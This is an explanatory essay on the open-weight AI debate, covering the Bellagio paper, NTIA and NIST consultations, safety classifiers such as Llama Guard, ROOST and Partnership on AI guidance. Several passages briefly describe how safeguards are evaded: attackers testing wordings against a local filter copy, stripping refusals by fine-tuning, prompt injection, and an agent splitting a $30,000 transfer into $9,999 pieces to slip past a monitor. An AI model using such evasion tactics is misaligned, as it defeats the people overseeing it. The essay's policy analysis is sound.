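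### Points that almost anyone could sign

Few people had denied that openness is a spectrum. Isaac had said much the same at the 2023 workshop, and the Columbia Convening had built a vocabulary around it. But being able to download a model's weights does not guarantee that people can benefit from them. *Beyond Release* (2025) developed this idea by separating access into resources, technical usability and usefulness. It then compared two open-weight and two closed models, and similar considerations applied to all four. Anyone may download Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, for example, but it has roughly three trillion parameters, so most people will depend on a company with enough hardware to run it.

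The claim that publishing weights magnifies both good and bad effects has so many exceptions that no result could contradict it. One acknowledged exception is a closed model with poor monitoring, which would not deliver the safety benefits people expect from closed models. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 reversed the expected roles of open and closed models, and *Hugging Face attack* (Wei, 2026) uses it to argue that closed models are not inherently safer. One incident supports that modest conclusion, but it cannot show how often the roles reverse.

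The distinction between open models and open-source software mattered most to Meta, which was calling Llama open source when its global AI policy director signed the paper. People still confuse the two in 2026. For example, Feng's headline refers to "open source models" and the line beneath it to "open-weight models".

### The 17 questions

The second half of the paper is longer than the first and more informative about the dispute. Bateman and colleagues sort the questions into five groups, each containing at least one crux that they leave for later.

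| Group | What the questions ask | Crux they postpone |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits and risks (4 questions)** | How much publishing weights matters, whether to agree on a list of harms, and how to handle slow, complex effects and rapid change in the industry | Whether open weights add much harm, and whether present abuses or loss of control should come first |
| **Better data (4)** | Which tests are needed, what better tests would achieve, how to monitor models after release, and what governments should test | Whether any test could show that a model is safe enough to publish |
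| **Tripwires and risk tolerance (3)** | Whether companies' risk thresholds work, what form they should take, and which other precautions exist | Where the line falls, and whether safeguards could make a dangerous model safe to open |
| **Domestic governance (3)** | How to divide responsibility between companies and the state, where the gaps are, and how to involve the public | Who decides, and whether to trust them |
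| **Global governance (3)** | What to govern internationally, how to overcome rivalry, and how rich countries should treat poorer ones | Whether restraint in one country achieves anything if another publishes |

The opening question is how important it is whether a developer publishes the weights. If it is not very important, most of the dispute is pointless. The signatories could not answer the question because there was little public information about how well closed developers catch misuse, and the evidence that open models help poorer countries was anecdotal. They also suggested that each new release might matter less as open models multiply. Openness advocates can cite this as a reason to worry less, but the paper also warns of changes so gradual that decision-makers fail to respond.

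Participants were most deeply split on the question about better tests. Some hoped that testing would show how close a model was to a danger zone. Others expected people to keep disagreeing about where that zone lies, so decision-makers would fall back on simpler rules, such as acting to prevent great harm before anyone has fully established its cause. The two groups would draw different conclusions from the same test score. According to the paper, people who profit from delay could also exploit the limits of testing, as happened with tobacco and greenhouse gases.

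The questions about thresholds postpone deciding where to draw the line, which the consensus had called the real debate. In 2024, the options ranged from a fixed amount of computing power, as in a US executive order, to verbal descriptions of a "frontier" model. A fixed number is easy to enforce but may be a poor measure of danger, while a description leaves a company room to interpret it in its own favour.

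Researchers have made progress on the list of precautions. The paper mentioned safeguards that are harder to remove, models that stop working in certain circumstances, and spending on society's defences against biological and cyber attacks. AISI has since published a table of techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models, with what its researchers describe as best-guess ratings of how effective and robust each one is.

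On the question of who decides, the signatories proposed independent foundations to set standards for release and compulsory insurance that would give insurers a reason to police risky behaviour, but did not choose between the two. The dispute over how to divide power between companies and the state is as much about trust as evidence, and a meeting of several days in Italy was unlikely to settle it.

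### Invitations and signatures

Carnegie invited people who disagreed but could probably write together. Four of the 18 authors worked for Carnegie, and several of the company participants were policy staff used to negotiating texts. No author came from OpenAI, although Jason Kwon, a senior executive there, gave feedback. None belonged to a group campaigning for a pause in AI development. *Open Source Generative AI* (2024) records that a workshop on open-source generative AI the month before included Yann LeCun of Meta and a researcher from Mistral, the French developer of open models, neither of whom was among the Bellagio authors. Agreement among a wider group would have been more significant, though it might have covered less.

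The absence of Chinese developers mattered most in hindsight. One author, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, studied China's AI industry, but none worked in it. Two years later, Chinese companies were publishing most of the strongest open models. No author came from an organisation based in a poorer country either, although one of the questions was how to treat such countries responsibly.

The joint text stated that its seven points did not commit its authors or their employers. This allowed an Anthropic researcher and a Meta policy director to both sign it. It also meant neither company had to change anything, and in July 2026 Meta signed the open letter that Anthropic's chief executive answered.

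The Bellagio meeting's privacy also had a drawback, because readers of its paper cannot tell who resisted the sentence on future models or what persuaded them to accept it. Viewers of the 2023 workshop, by contrast, could see that Cihon wanted duties for every open developer and that Ho first asked whether any were necessary. Bateman and colleagues write that attendees co-signed the document, but they don't say whether anyone who attended declined to sign.

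Organisers could keep individual signatures and also poll participants privately. The poll would describe five models of increasing capability and ask whether the developer of each should publish the weights, stage the release or withhold them. Printing the totals beside the joint text would show readers whether the signatories meant roughly the same thing by "a select subset".

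## Holding public consultations: NTIA and NIST

Carnegie chose who came to Bellagio, and the people who signed the paper had to agree on its wording. Anyone can reply to a public consultation, but respondents don't have to answer each other, and the agency writes the result alone. The US government held two consultations on these questions in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked whether the government should restrict open weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, asked for comments on its draft advice to developers about preventing misuse.

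### The order and the questions

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models whose weights are widely available, and to report to the president on their risks, their benefits and possible rules. The order did not itself restrict open weights. NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, was responsible for the consultation and the report.

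The order was about "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

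NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 21 February and gave people five weeks to answer more than 50 questions. When the inquiry was announced, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said that the accessibility of open models unleashed innovation but also posed serious risks.

Many of NTIA's questions were about facts that could change a reader's conclusion, such as how long an open model takes to match a closed one, whether anyone can regain control of published weights, and how the risks of open models compare with those of closed models and other sources of information. Others were about definitions, such as whether weights become "widely available" when 10,000 organisations have them or only when a million do. NTIA also asked who should set safety standards for sites that host models, which is partly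 a question about whom to trust.

### What people replied

NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. The notes to NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of its final report, quote several replies on how to compare the risks of open models with existing ones:

- **Databricks**, a software company, wrote that the benefits substantially outweigh the marginal risks, so developers should be free to publish even frontier models.
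- **GitHub** wanted comparisons with closed models, books and web searches, and said the evidence did not justify government restrictions.
- **The Center for Democracy and Technology** added smaller models to the comparison, because they carry similar risks and would be much harder to control.
- **The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security**, which studies biological threats, cited Kapoor and colleagues and agreed that marginal risk was important.

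NTIA concluded that commenters generally agreed on using marginal risk. But commenters did not all propose the same baseline, and a group worried about pandemics could accept the concept without accepting GitHub's conclusion. The consultation did not require either organisation to respond to the other's argument, whereas at an expert meeting someone could have asked GitHub what evidence would justify restrictions.

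Respondents agreed more fully that openness is a spectrum. The Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, wrote that supposedly open systems offer different levels of access, with different benefits and risks. Google and Intel also described openness as a gradient. These replies came a month before the Bellagio meeting, where hardly anyone had to concede anything to accept the same point.

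Withers (2024) wrote in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, for the think tank CNAS, that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the time open models take to catch up with closed ones. But the UK's AI Security Institute later found that, in cybersecurity at least, the gap was shorter in mid-2026 than for most of 2025.

### A strict test for marginal risk

The report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), came out on 30 July 2024. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

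1. Open models pose more of it than closed models do.
2. These large models pose more of it than smaller models or other technology, such as search engines.
3. Future open models would add to what people can already do with the open models available now.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. The last condition matters mainly for policies that would restrict weights, since nobody can withdraw the models already released.

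Together the conditions are hard to meet. In the earlier example of a novice attempting a dangerous task, the new open model raised the success rate by eight points compared with a web search, but by only one compared with the best existing open model. Only that one point would count under all three conditions. NTIA recognised that this reasoning could be misused, and warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

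NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction than information on the internet did. It found the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, and thought open models might help attackers most with fraudulent messages in the near term.

NTIA's inquiry had two important gaps, both caused by its cut-off of 10 billion parameters. The models that people use to make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, are well below that size, so the harm with the clearest evidence came mostly from models outside the report's scope. Size was also becoming a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B was below the cut-off but beat Llama 2 70B, which was above it, on several benchmarks.

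The other gap was loss of control, even though the order had listed it. NTIA addressed it only in an endnote, saying that AI agents were still too limited for a meaningful discussion. It noted, however, that people can remove an open model's safeguards and give the model more permissions than its developer intended. Kapoor and colleagues had also set takeover aside in a footnote, so this was the second major assessment to leave out the main concern of some restriction advocates.

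### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA considered three policies, which the table summarises.

| Policy | What the government might do | Main argument for it | Main argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrict weights** | Ban some releases, control exports, or require licences or staged release | Fewer malicious people and hostile states could build on the models | Research would suffer, and developers in other countries could still publish |
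| **Monitor and prepare** | Test models, track warning signs and build the capacity to respond | The government could aim its response at specific risks | It costs money and may burden small companies |
| **Accept or promote openness** | Leave developers alone, or support them with subsidies and government purchases | Innovation and research would benefit most | The government would learn less about new risks and could do less about them |

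The NTIA report concluded that there was not enough evidence to show that restrictions on model weights were warranted, or that they never would be. It therefore recommended that the government monitor rather than restrict weights for the time being, but keep the option of restrictions for certain future models.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that supports open models, called NTIA's recommendation an important landmark and said concrete evidence did not support many of the arguments for restrictions. This account is accurate but incomplete, since someone who favors restrictions could equally point out that NTIA had refused to rule them out.

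NTIA set a higher bar for restricting model weights than for leaving them open. It wrote that restrictions would heavily burden open developers and should require significant evidence of risk. It also wanted the marginal risks to substantially outweigh the marginal benefits before the government intervened. Weights would stay open if the evidence was inconclusive, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, as openness advocates had asked.

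The objections to restriction have become more pressing since 2024 because Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open models. NTIA mentioned export law as a possible basis for restrictions but did not examine the legal questions in detail. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that such controls can still work after a developer publishes the weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

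### A cycle without thresholds

Monitoring would be a cycle in which officials collected evidence about what models can do, compared it with thresholds for each risk, and acted if the models crossed them. They could restrict model weights, but they could also control dangerous materials or improve email filters. NTIA admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

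Evidence about an open model may arrive only after its release, so NTIA proposed studying closed models as an early warning, since open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. It wanted independent or government audits of the most capable closed models, and wanted these to be compulsory where the law allowed. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it.

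In 2024, NTIA expected the runway to last months or years. By late 2026, estimates put it at three to seven months. In that time, officials would have to test the closed model, agree that it was dangerous, find the legal authority to act and persuade other countries to do the same. The plan therefore depends on officials deciding in advance which test results would make them act.

NTIA recommended that the government develop thresholds for when to consider restricting models, but did not set them itself. Its fact sheet also described this as a future task (NTIA, 2024). An appendix shows how a threshold might work for one risk, a person inside the United States using AI to build a weapon. Officials would ask how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to buy, and a table shows when restricting models would be among the options.

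| Where the person can get the materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Local shop or internet** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Specialist supplier, no legal limits** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Specialist supplier, light regulation** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Specialist supplier, heavy regulation** | Yes | Yes | No | No |

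NTIA stressed that the example illustrated a process and did not propose actual thresholds. It is still the most concrete part of the report, because two people could fill in the table separately and see where they differ. NTIA did not say how sure officials would need to be, which a real threshold would have to specify. Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4, for example, concerned people with basic technical training, which roughly matches the bachelor's degree column, where restriction is always an option. But the template is based on whether such people *can* make the weapon, and Anthropic reported only that it could not rule out that the model would seriously help them.

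### NIST's advice to developers

While NTIA considered what the government should do, the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, was writing voluntary guidance for companies. The first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, also appeared in July 2024. People usually call it AI 800-1.

The institute set out seven objectives, from anticipating misuse before training a model to reporting incidents after its release. Like NTIA, it asked for risk thresholds, but it let each company choose its own, whereas NTIA wanted the government to set them. A developer would list the ways people might misuse its model, decide how much risk of each was unacceptable, and publish the weights only if the risk was below that level.

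The most detailed objections came from the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that IBM and Meta launched in 2023. It complained that the institute placed too much responsibility on a model's original developer, who cannot supervise every business that later adapts the model. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, made the same point and said it applied particularly to open models. The AI Alliance also objected that protecting a model from theft makes little sense if the developer intends to give it away. It noted too that the institute had listed seven unsolved problems in managing misuse but made recommendations as if developers could already solve them.

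The AI Alliance's complaint about marginal risk was weaker. The group quoted NTIA's report and asked NIST to adopt the same standard. But NIST's July draft already included guidance for developers to compare a model's usefulness to an attacker with that of other available tools, and cited Kapoor and colleagues. NIST had also advised developers to weigh benefits when setting thresholds.

The AI Alliance was right that advice to monitor users and withdraw access suits closed models better. The institute had partly allowed for this by asking developers of open models to look for other ways to detect misuse and to use what they learned when deciding on later releases. But because these developers cannot withdraw a model after releasing it, any version of the guidance would have required more of them before release.

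The AI Alliance said NIST should recommend that open developers try to provoke misuse of their models before release, fine-tune the models to be safer, and provide guides and safety tools to businesses that adapt them. It also supported rewards for people who report flaws. A restriction advocate would accept all these measures, but would add that an attacker can ignore the guides and undo the fine-tuning with further training.

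### What changed in the second draft

NIST received feedback from more than 70 experts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the revised version, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main improvements, including a stronger emphasis on marginal risk and advice better suited to open models. The revised version also contains some changes that are not on NIST's list.

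| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Marginal risk** | Compare the model with other tools when assessing its impact | The guidance applies only to the risk a model adds |
| **Who is responsible** | Mainly the original developer, with a paragraph on others | Still mainly the developer, with a section on eight other groups |
| **Theft** | Manage the risks of "model theft" | Prevent "unauthorized access", "if necessary" |
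| **Unacceptable risk** | Set a threshold for each kind of misuse | Match safeguards to the model's expected abilities and consider risk tolerance |
| **Risk not under control** | Modify, delay or cancel the deployment | Modify or delay the deployment |
| **Publishing weights** | Consider when this is appropriate | Consider offering the model through a service first |

The AI Alliance had asked for the changes to marginal risk, responsibility and theft, and later reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. It had not directly requested the change on unacceptable risk, which is more significant. Under the July version, a company following the guidance would have written down a level of risk at which it would not release a model. Under the January version, it could explain why its safeguards were adequate without naming that level. This would make it harder for an outsider to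 tell whether the company had lowered its standards to fit a model it wanted to release.

The January draft also gave advocates of restriction some of what they had asked for. It recommends staged release for weights more clearly and adds long appendices on biological, chemical and cyber misuse. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for safety rules for powerful AI, welcomed the revision in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) and said several changes matched its earlier feedback.

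This consultation left a better record than the Bellagio meeting did, because anyone can compare the AI Alliance's comments with the two drafts and see what NIST changed. The Bellagio record does not show which side conceded on which sentence. But NIST did not need either side to agree to the result, and although both praised it, they might not apply it to the same model in the same way.

### After the change of administration

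Five days after NIST published the second draft, Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. The guidance also rested on an earlier law, and NIST kept the comment period open until 15 March. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The guidance seems to have stalled. In March 2026, Werner updated *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), still calling the guidance a draft and describing it as active as of August 2025. Developers can use the January 2025 version, but it is voluntary, and many now have their own safety frameworks.

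The new administration went further than the old one in supporting open weights. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, said the government should create a supportive environment for open models and left the decision to release weights to developers. It promised researchers and start-ups better access to computing power. It also gave NTIA the new job of bringing people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

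In 2024, NTIA considered promoting openness but chose monitoring instead, though it also supported subsidies. The reasons for supporting open models changed as well. NTIA had emphasised research, competition and privacy, and the Action Plan added that American open models could become global standards and so had geostrategic value. A government that wants its country's models to spread worldwide has less reason to look for grounds to restrict them.

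Yet the Action Plan kept part of the monitoring. It directed CAISI to evaluate leading AI systems for national security risks and to study Chinese models for problems including censorship and official talking points. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September. In July 2026, it and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, and NIST published the results before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. This was close to what NTIA had wanted, since officials learned about the model's abilities while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. CAISI's later assessments of Z.ai's models added evidence about how quickly open models were catching up.

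The federal government therefore does much of the collecting and some of the evaluating that NTIA proposed, with more attention to China and less to the benefits of open models. But neither NTIA's report nor the Action Plan specifies what officials should do when an open model scores above a certain level. When CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, Americans were already arguing about limits on Chinese models, but neither document had set a threshold for judging whether its score was too high.

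## Offering safety tools as an answer to critics

While governments were deciding whether to restrict open weights, openness advocates answered their critics by publishing free safety tools. The tools help people who build products on open models to block harmful requests, catch dangerous answers and report abuse. They rest on the idea, stated in *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* (François, Bdeir and Péran, 2024), that safety is a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. If that is right, a developer can publish a model's weights and leave much of the protection to the people who build on the model.

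### How a safety classifier works

A safety classifier is a program, often a small language model, that checks whether text or an image breaks a set of rules. A developer can use one to screen what users send to the main model and another to screen what the model produces. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) recommended doing both. Purple Llama was a collection of free safety tools, and its first release contained cybersecurity tests and a classifier called Llama Guard.

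A chatbot that uses Llama Guard works roughly like this:

1. The developer writes the rules as numbered categories, each with a description of what is safe and unsafe.
2. When a user sends a message, the application passes it to Llama Guard along with the rules and an instruction to judge the user's side of the conversation.
3. Llama Guard returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the message is unsafe, lists the categories it violates.
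4. If the message is safe, the main model writes a reply.
5. The application sends the conversation to Llama Guard again, now with an instruction to judge the reply, and shows the user only a reply that passes.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) shows why the second check matters with an example. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is harmless, so a filter on users' messages would let it through, but the answer counts as criminal planning.

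To train Llama Guard, Meta took opening messages from a dataset published by Anthropic, had a version of Llama write replies, and asked its own testers to label both, producing 13,997 labelled pairs. Meta also wanted the classifier to follow whatever rules a developer supplied, so in some training examples it deleted the rule that a message had broken and changed the label to "safe". A company that makes software for crime novelists could therefore leave out the rule on criminal planning.

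Only 166 of the example messages were about guns and illegal weapons, a category that also includes explosives and chemical and biological weapons. Nearly 4,000 were about other criminal plans. Llama Guard could help a shop keep its chatbot polite and lawful, but Meta had not designed it to defend against the catastrophic misuse that restriction advocates fear most.

Every classifier also misses some harmful messages and blocks some harmless ones, and harmless messages usually far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 daily messages are harmful, and its filter blocks 90% of those but also 2% of the harmless ones. It would block 900 harmful messages and 1,980 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of the blocked messages would be harmless. The developer can make the filter less strict, but then more harmful messages get through.

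Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found another weakness at the launch. In *Announcing Purple Llama*, he complained that Meta's materials mentioned prompt injection only once and described it incorrectly. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Meta later added a separate classifier for these attacks. In April 2025, it released Llama Guard 4, which checks images as well as text (Meta, 2025). On its *Llama Protections* page, the company now warns that no single guardrail can prevent every risk and advises developers to combine several.

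### OpenAI's version

OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed, joined the effort in October 2025 with two open-weight classifiers called gpt-oss-safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifiers take the written rules and the content together, reason about how the rules apply, and return a decision with their reasoning. A traditional classifier instead infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples, so its developer must retrain it whenever the rules change.

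Developers can therefore change their rules by editing a document. A gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, and a shop could use it to find fake reviews. A security company could write rules that let its analysts submit real attack commands. Closed providers' filters blocked such commands when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in to its systems.

OpenAI tested the models by giving them several sets of rules at once and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model did this 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for the similar tool OpenAI uses internally. A single decision is easier than this test, so the figures do not mean that the model gets most individual decisions wrong.

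The models are also slow and expensive to run. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that needs a closer look. Even so, in some recent launches it used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning, which a small company might be unwilling to match. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than these models, and that the models' reasoning may contain invented material, so a moderator who has to justify a decision should not rely on the model's explanation alone.

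### The second Columbia Convening

On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 45 people to San Francisco to discuss what such tools could do and what was missing. The first Columbia Convening, that February, was about the meaning of "open". Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* describes how a working group of 12 spent six weeks on a 40-page background document, which gave participants something specific to criticise and extend.

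The participants were a somewhat broader group than in February. They included people from Google DeepMind and the US AI Safety Institute, and David Krueger, the professor who doubts that tests can show an AI system to be safe. There was still nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The organisers wanted approaches to safety that embodied the values of openness, so participants were not there to decide whether some models should stay closed.

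The participants worked in five tracks, which became the five parts of a research agenda for the AI Action Summit in Paris the following February. The full proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), describe the gaps they found:

- **Definitions of harm:** Most lists of AI risks concentrate on the people using a system. They pay less attention to people whom others use it on, such as welfare claimants or civilians in a war.
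- **Safety tools:** Developers had many tools to choose from, but the tools often duplicated each other or did not work together. An earlier review had also found that many tools in an official catalogue relied on faulty or discredited measures.
- **Content classifiers:** Of the 20 filters in the group's comparison, 13 worked only in English, 19 handled only text, and just two explained their decisions.
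- **AI agents:** A filter that checks one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. A banking agent that wanted to avoid an alert on a $30,000 transfer could make three transfers of $9,999 instead.
- **Public participation:** Developers seldom ask the communities that AI affects which risks matter to them, and researchers do not yet know how to involve people without exploiting their unpaid work.

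The work on agents may interest people who worry about loss of control. François and colleagues suggest using a second AI model to monitor everything an agent does and detect when harmless steps add up to a harmful plan. That would help only if whoever ran the agent also chose to run the monitor.

The most serious gap was in child safety, where the tools were weakest. The group found no open benchmark for testing whether a model produces sexual images of children. The main filters compare an image with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, so they miss newly generated images. Researchers also struggle to build better tools because possessing the images needed for testing is often illegal. Openness advocates had already conceded that open image models made this abuse worse, and the evidence of harm was stronger here than for any other risk.

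François and colleagues say they concentrated on accidents and on deliberate misuse by people with little skill, and set aside attacks by experienced adversaries. They argue that the debate about openness has centered too much on malicious people, when casual abuse, careless deployment and well-meaning developers account for many of today's most pressing risks. This is a reasonable choice for a group that wants to help developers, but it means the agenda hardly addresses the case for withholding weights.

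### ROOST

The convening's clearest practical successor is ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that its founders developed at Columbia and launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. François, in *Launching ROOST*, put its initial funding at $28 million. The founding partners were Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox and several philanthropic groups, including some linked to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Mozilla, Hugging Face and Microsoft joined as launch partners. ROOST therefore has support from companies that disagree about open weights.

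Its premise is that every online platform needs much the same safety software, but only the largest can afford to build it. By late 2026 ROOST offered three main products:

- **Osprey** applies a platform's rules to activity as it happens and helps staff investigate coordinated abuse. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it, and ROOST reports that it processes more than 50 million events a day.
- **Coop** sends suspicious content to human reviewers, records their decisions and files reports of child sexual abuse material with the US clearing house for such reports. Version 1.0 came out in June 2026.
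- **The ROOST Model Community** collects open classifiers, including gpt-oss-safeguard and newer ones from Mistral, Roblox and the Canadian research institute Mila.

Some evidence suggests that these products are useful, though it comes from ROOST and its users. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* mentions an unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users that expects to cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%, but lower spending is not evidence that a platform catches more abuse. In November 2026, ROOST launched independent research into how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material, which should provide better evidence on one of the gaps the convening had found two years earlier.

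Most of this work deals with what people post and send online rather than what a model can do. It could help moderators handle the surge in AI-generated abuse images that David Thiel and colleagues had warned about. But reviewers using Coop won't see the instructions a model gives to someone running it on their own computer.

### The AI Alliance

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023, both works on AI safety and promotes open AI. It began with more than 50 participants, and its plans included a catalogue of vetted safety, security and trust tools (Datanami, 2023). In 2024 it published a guide to AI trust and safety, which it planned to keep updating. According to IBM's *AI Alliance Announces Expansion to Indonesia* (2026), the alliance had grown to 195 member organisations in 29 countries by February 2026.

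The AI Alliance did not start with a comparable fund of its own. At the launch, IBM said it had committed about $100 million to university AI research over five years, but Weiss (2023) reported that the alliance was still working out how to govern its projects. In June 2025, the alliance split into two non-profits, partly to raise money (AI Alliance, 2025). One runs research and education, and the other works on technology, standards and advocacy. People from IBM and Meta co-chair both.

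Safety remains one of the AI Alliance's focus areas, but its most prominent project of 2026, Project Tapestry, aims to build a shared foundation for "open and sovereign AI". The alliance launched the project in April and reached the first milestone in September. Critics have some reason to ask how much the alliance prioritises safety when it also campaigns for open models. In its comments on NIST's draft guidance, however, the alliance supported testing models for misuse before release, so its advocacy and its safety work do not always conflict.

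### Who could do what

Safety tools are of little use unless someone is responsible for using them. In April 2024, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, held a workshop with GitHub on how to divide the work. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* follows an open model from its original developer to its users and assigns 15 measures to four groups along the way. The table lists the main measures.

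| Who | What they do | What the guidance asks of them | Where their control ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model providers** | Train a model and publish its weights | Filter the training data, test for misuse, consider a staged release, and supply instructions and safety tools | They cannot shut down systems that others build on the weights |
| **Model adapters** | Fine-tune the model for a new purpose | Keep or strengthen its safeguards and test the altered version | They may not see how people use it |
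| **Hosting services** | Store models for download or run them for users | Review complaints, remove models that break the rules, and monitor the ones they run | They cannot monitor copies that people have downloaded |
| **Application developers** | Build products on the model | Add filters, watch for misuse and cut off abusive users | They may not foresee every misuse |

The groups could work together, for example, against sexual images made without consent. The provider can keep harmful pictures out of the training data, and the adapter can add a filter. A hosting service can remove models that people have tuned to produce such images, and an application developer can give victims a way to report them. Social media companies, which are outside the four groups, can limit how far the images spread. Each measure may fail, but an abuser who gets past one still faces the others.

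The guidance sets stricter expectations for providers than many openness advocates had been willing to accept from regulators. It relays a suggestion that open models should be tested more strictly than closed ones because there are fewer ways to fix problems after release. Testers might even fine-tune a model to behave as badly as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss a year later. The Partnership on AI recommends starting with restricted access for models that can act directly in the real world or learn by themselves beyond what current AI can do. The workshop did not settle which test results should stop a release.

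Dividing the work also makes it easier for each group to assume that another is doing it. A provider may expect application developers to add filters, while the developers expect the model to be safe already. With a closed model, one company often does all four jobs, so it is clearer who is to blame. The guidance recommends better communication between the groups, but the guidance is voluntary, so a careless company can ignore it.

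### Users who leave the tools out

The main weakness of the offer is that a classifier like Llama Guard is a separate program, so someone who downloads an open model can choose not to run it. That is even easier than training away the model's refusals. Users could skip Stable Diffusion's safety filter in the same way. A safeguard inside the weights would be harder to leave out, provided it survived tampering.

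Publishing a filter may also help attackers, since they can try different wordings on their own copy until one gets through. François and colleagues respond by quoting CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which observed that most security experts think publishing defensive tools does more good than harm. The comparison with cybersecurity works well for a platform that can change its filter when attackers find a way around it, but it doesn't help with someone who uses a model without a filter.

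Openness advocates reasonably reply that most harm has to pass through a platform, host or application, where the tools do apply. A fraudster needs to reach victims by email or social media. A teenager in distress is probably talking to a company's chatbot, not running a model on a home computer. Most people will use the largest open models through a hosting service, which can monitor requests much as a closed developer does. Bommasani and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2023.

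The reply is convincing for accidents and casual abuse, because people in those cases have no particular reason to avoid a filter. It is weaker for determined attackers, who have good reason to avoid one. Suppose filtered services handle 95% of all use of an open model and stop nine in ten harmful requests. If attackers used those services as often as everyone else, the filters would stop about 86% of their requests. If attackers sent half their requests to unfiltered private copies instead, that figure would fall to 45%. The share of ordinary use that passes through a filter is therefore a poor estimate of the share of attacks that does.

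How much this matters depends on the harm. Stopping 45% of fraudulent messages would spare many victims, and email filters would catch some of the rest. But a single successful attack with a biological weapon could kill more people than all the fraud combined, and the attacker might never post anything or use a hosted application. The Partnership on AI comes close to conceding this when it distinguishes careless use from deliberate misuse and suggests that misuse may call for measures outside AI, such as stronger security in biological laboratories.

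Sexual images are also a difficult case for the reply. ROOST's tools could help platforms limit their spread, but people can also make and share them privately, as Kapoor and colleagues had pointed out.

The offer should therefore persuade a critic whose main worry is careless companies, and perhaps one who worries about common crime. It gives a critic who fears skilled attackers little reason to change their mind, because François and colleagues deliberately left those attackers out. Better figures could narrow the remaining disagreement about common crime. The Partnership on AI asks hosting services and application developers to publish regular reports on misuse. If investigators also recorded whether offenders had used a hosted model or a private copy, both sides could see how much harm passes through services that could have installed a filter.

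## Testing whether safeguards survive the release of weights

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can delete a separate safety filter, so researchers have tried to build protection into the weights. Tamper resistance is how well such protection survives attempts to remove it.

Tamper resistance is a crux for many restriction advocates, as it is for Ruth in the invented example. If a published model's safeguards survived attempts to remove them, releasing the weights would be much less risky, and the case for withholding them would have to rely on other worries, such as loss of control.

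Lasting safeguards would also take away the freedom to overrule a model's developer, which openness advocates value. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, an open model with permanent refusals might have been as unhelpful as the closed ones. The two sides would therefore have to agree on which abilities to restrict and how hard those restrictions should be to remove.

### What counts as surviving

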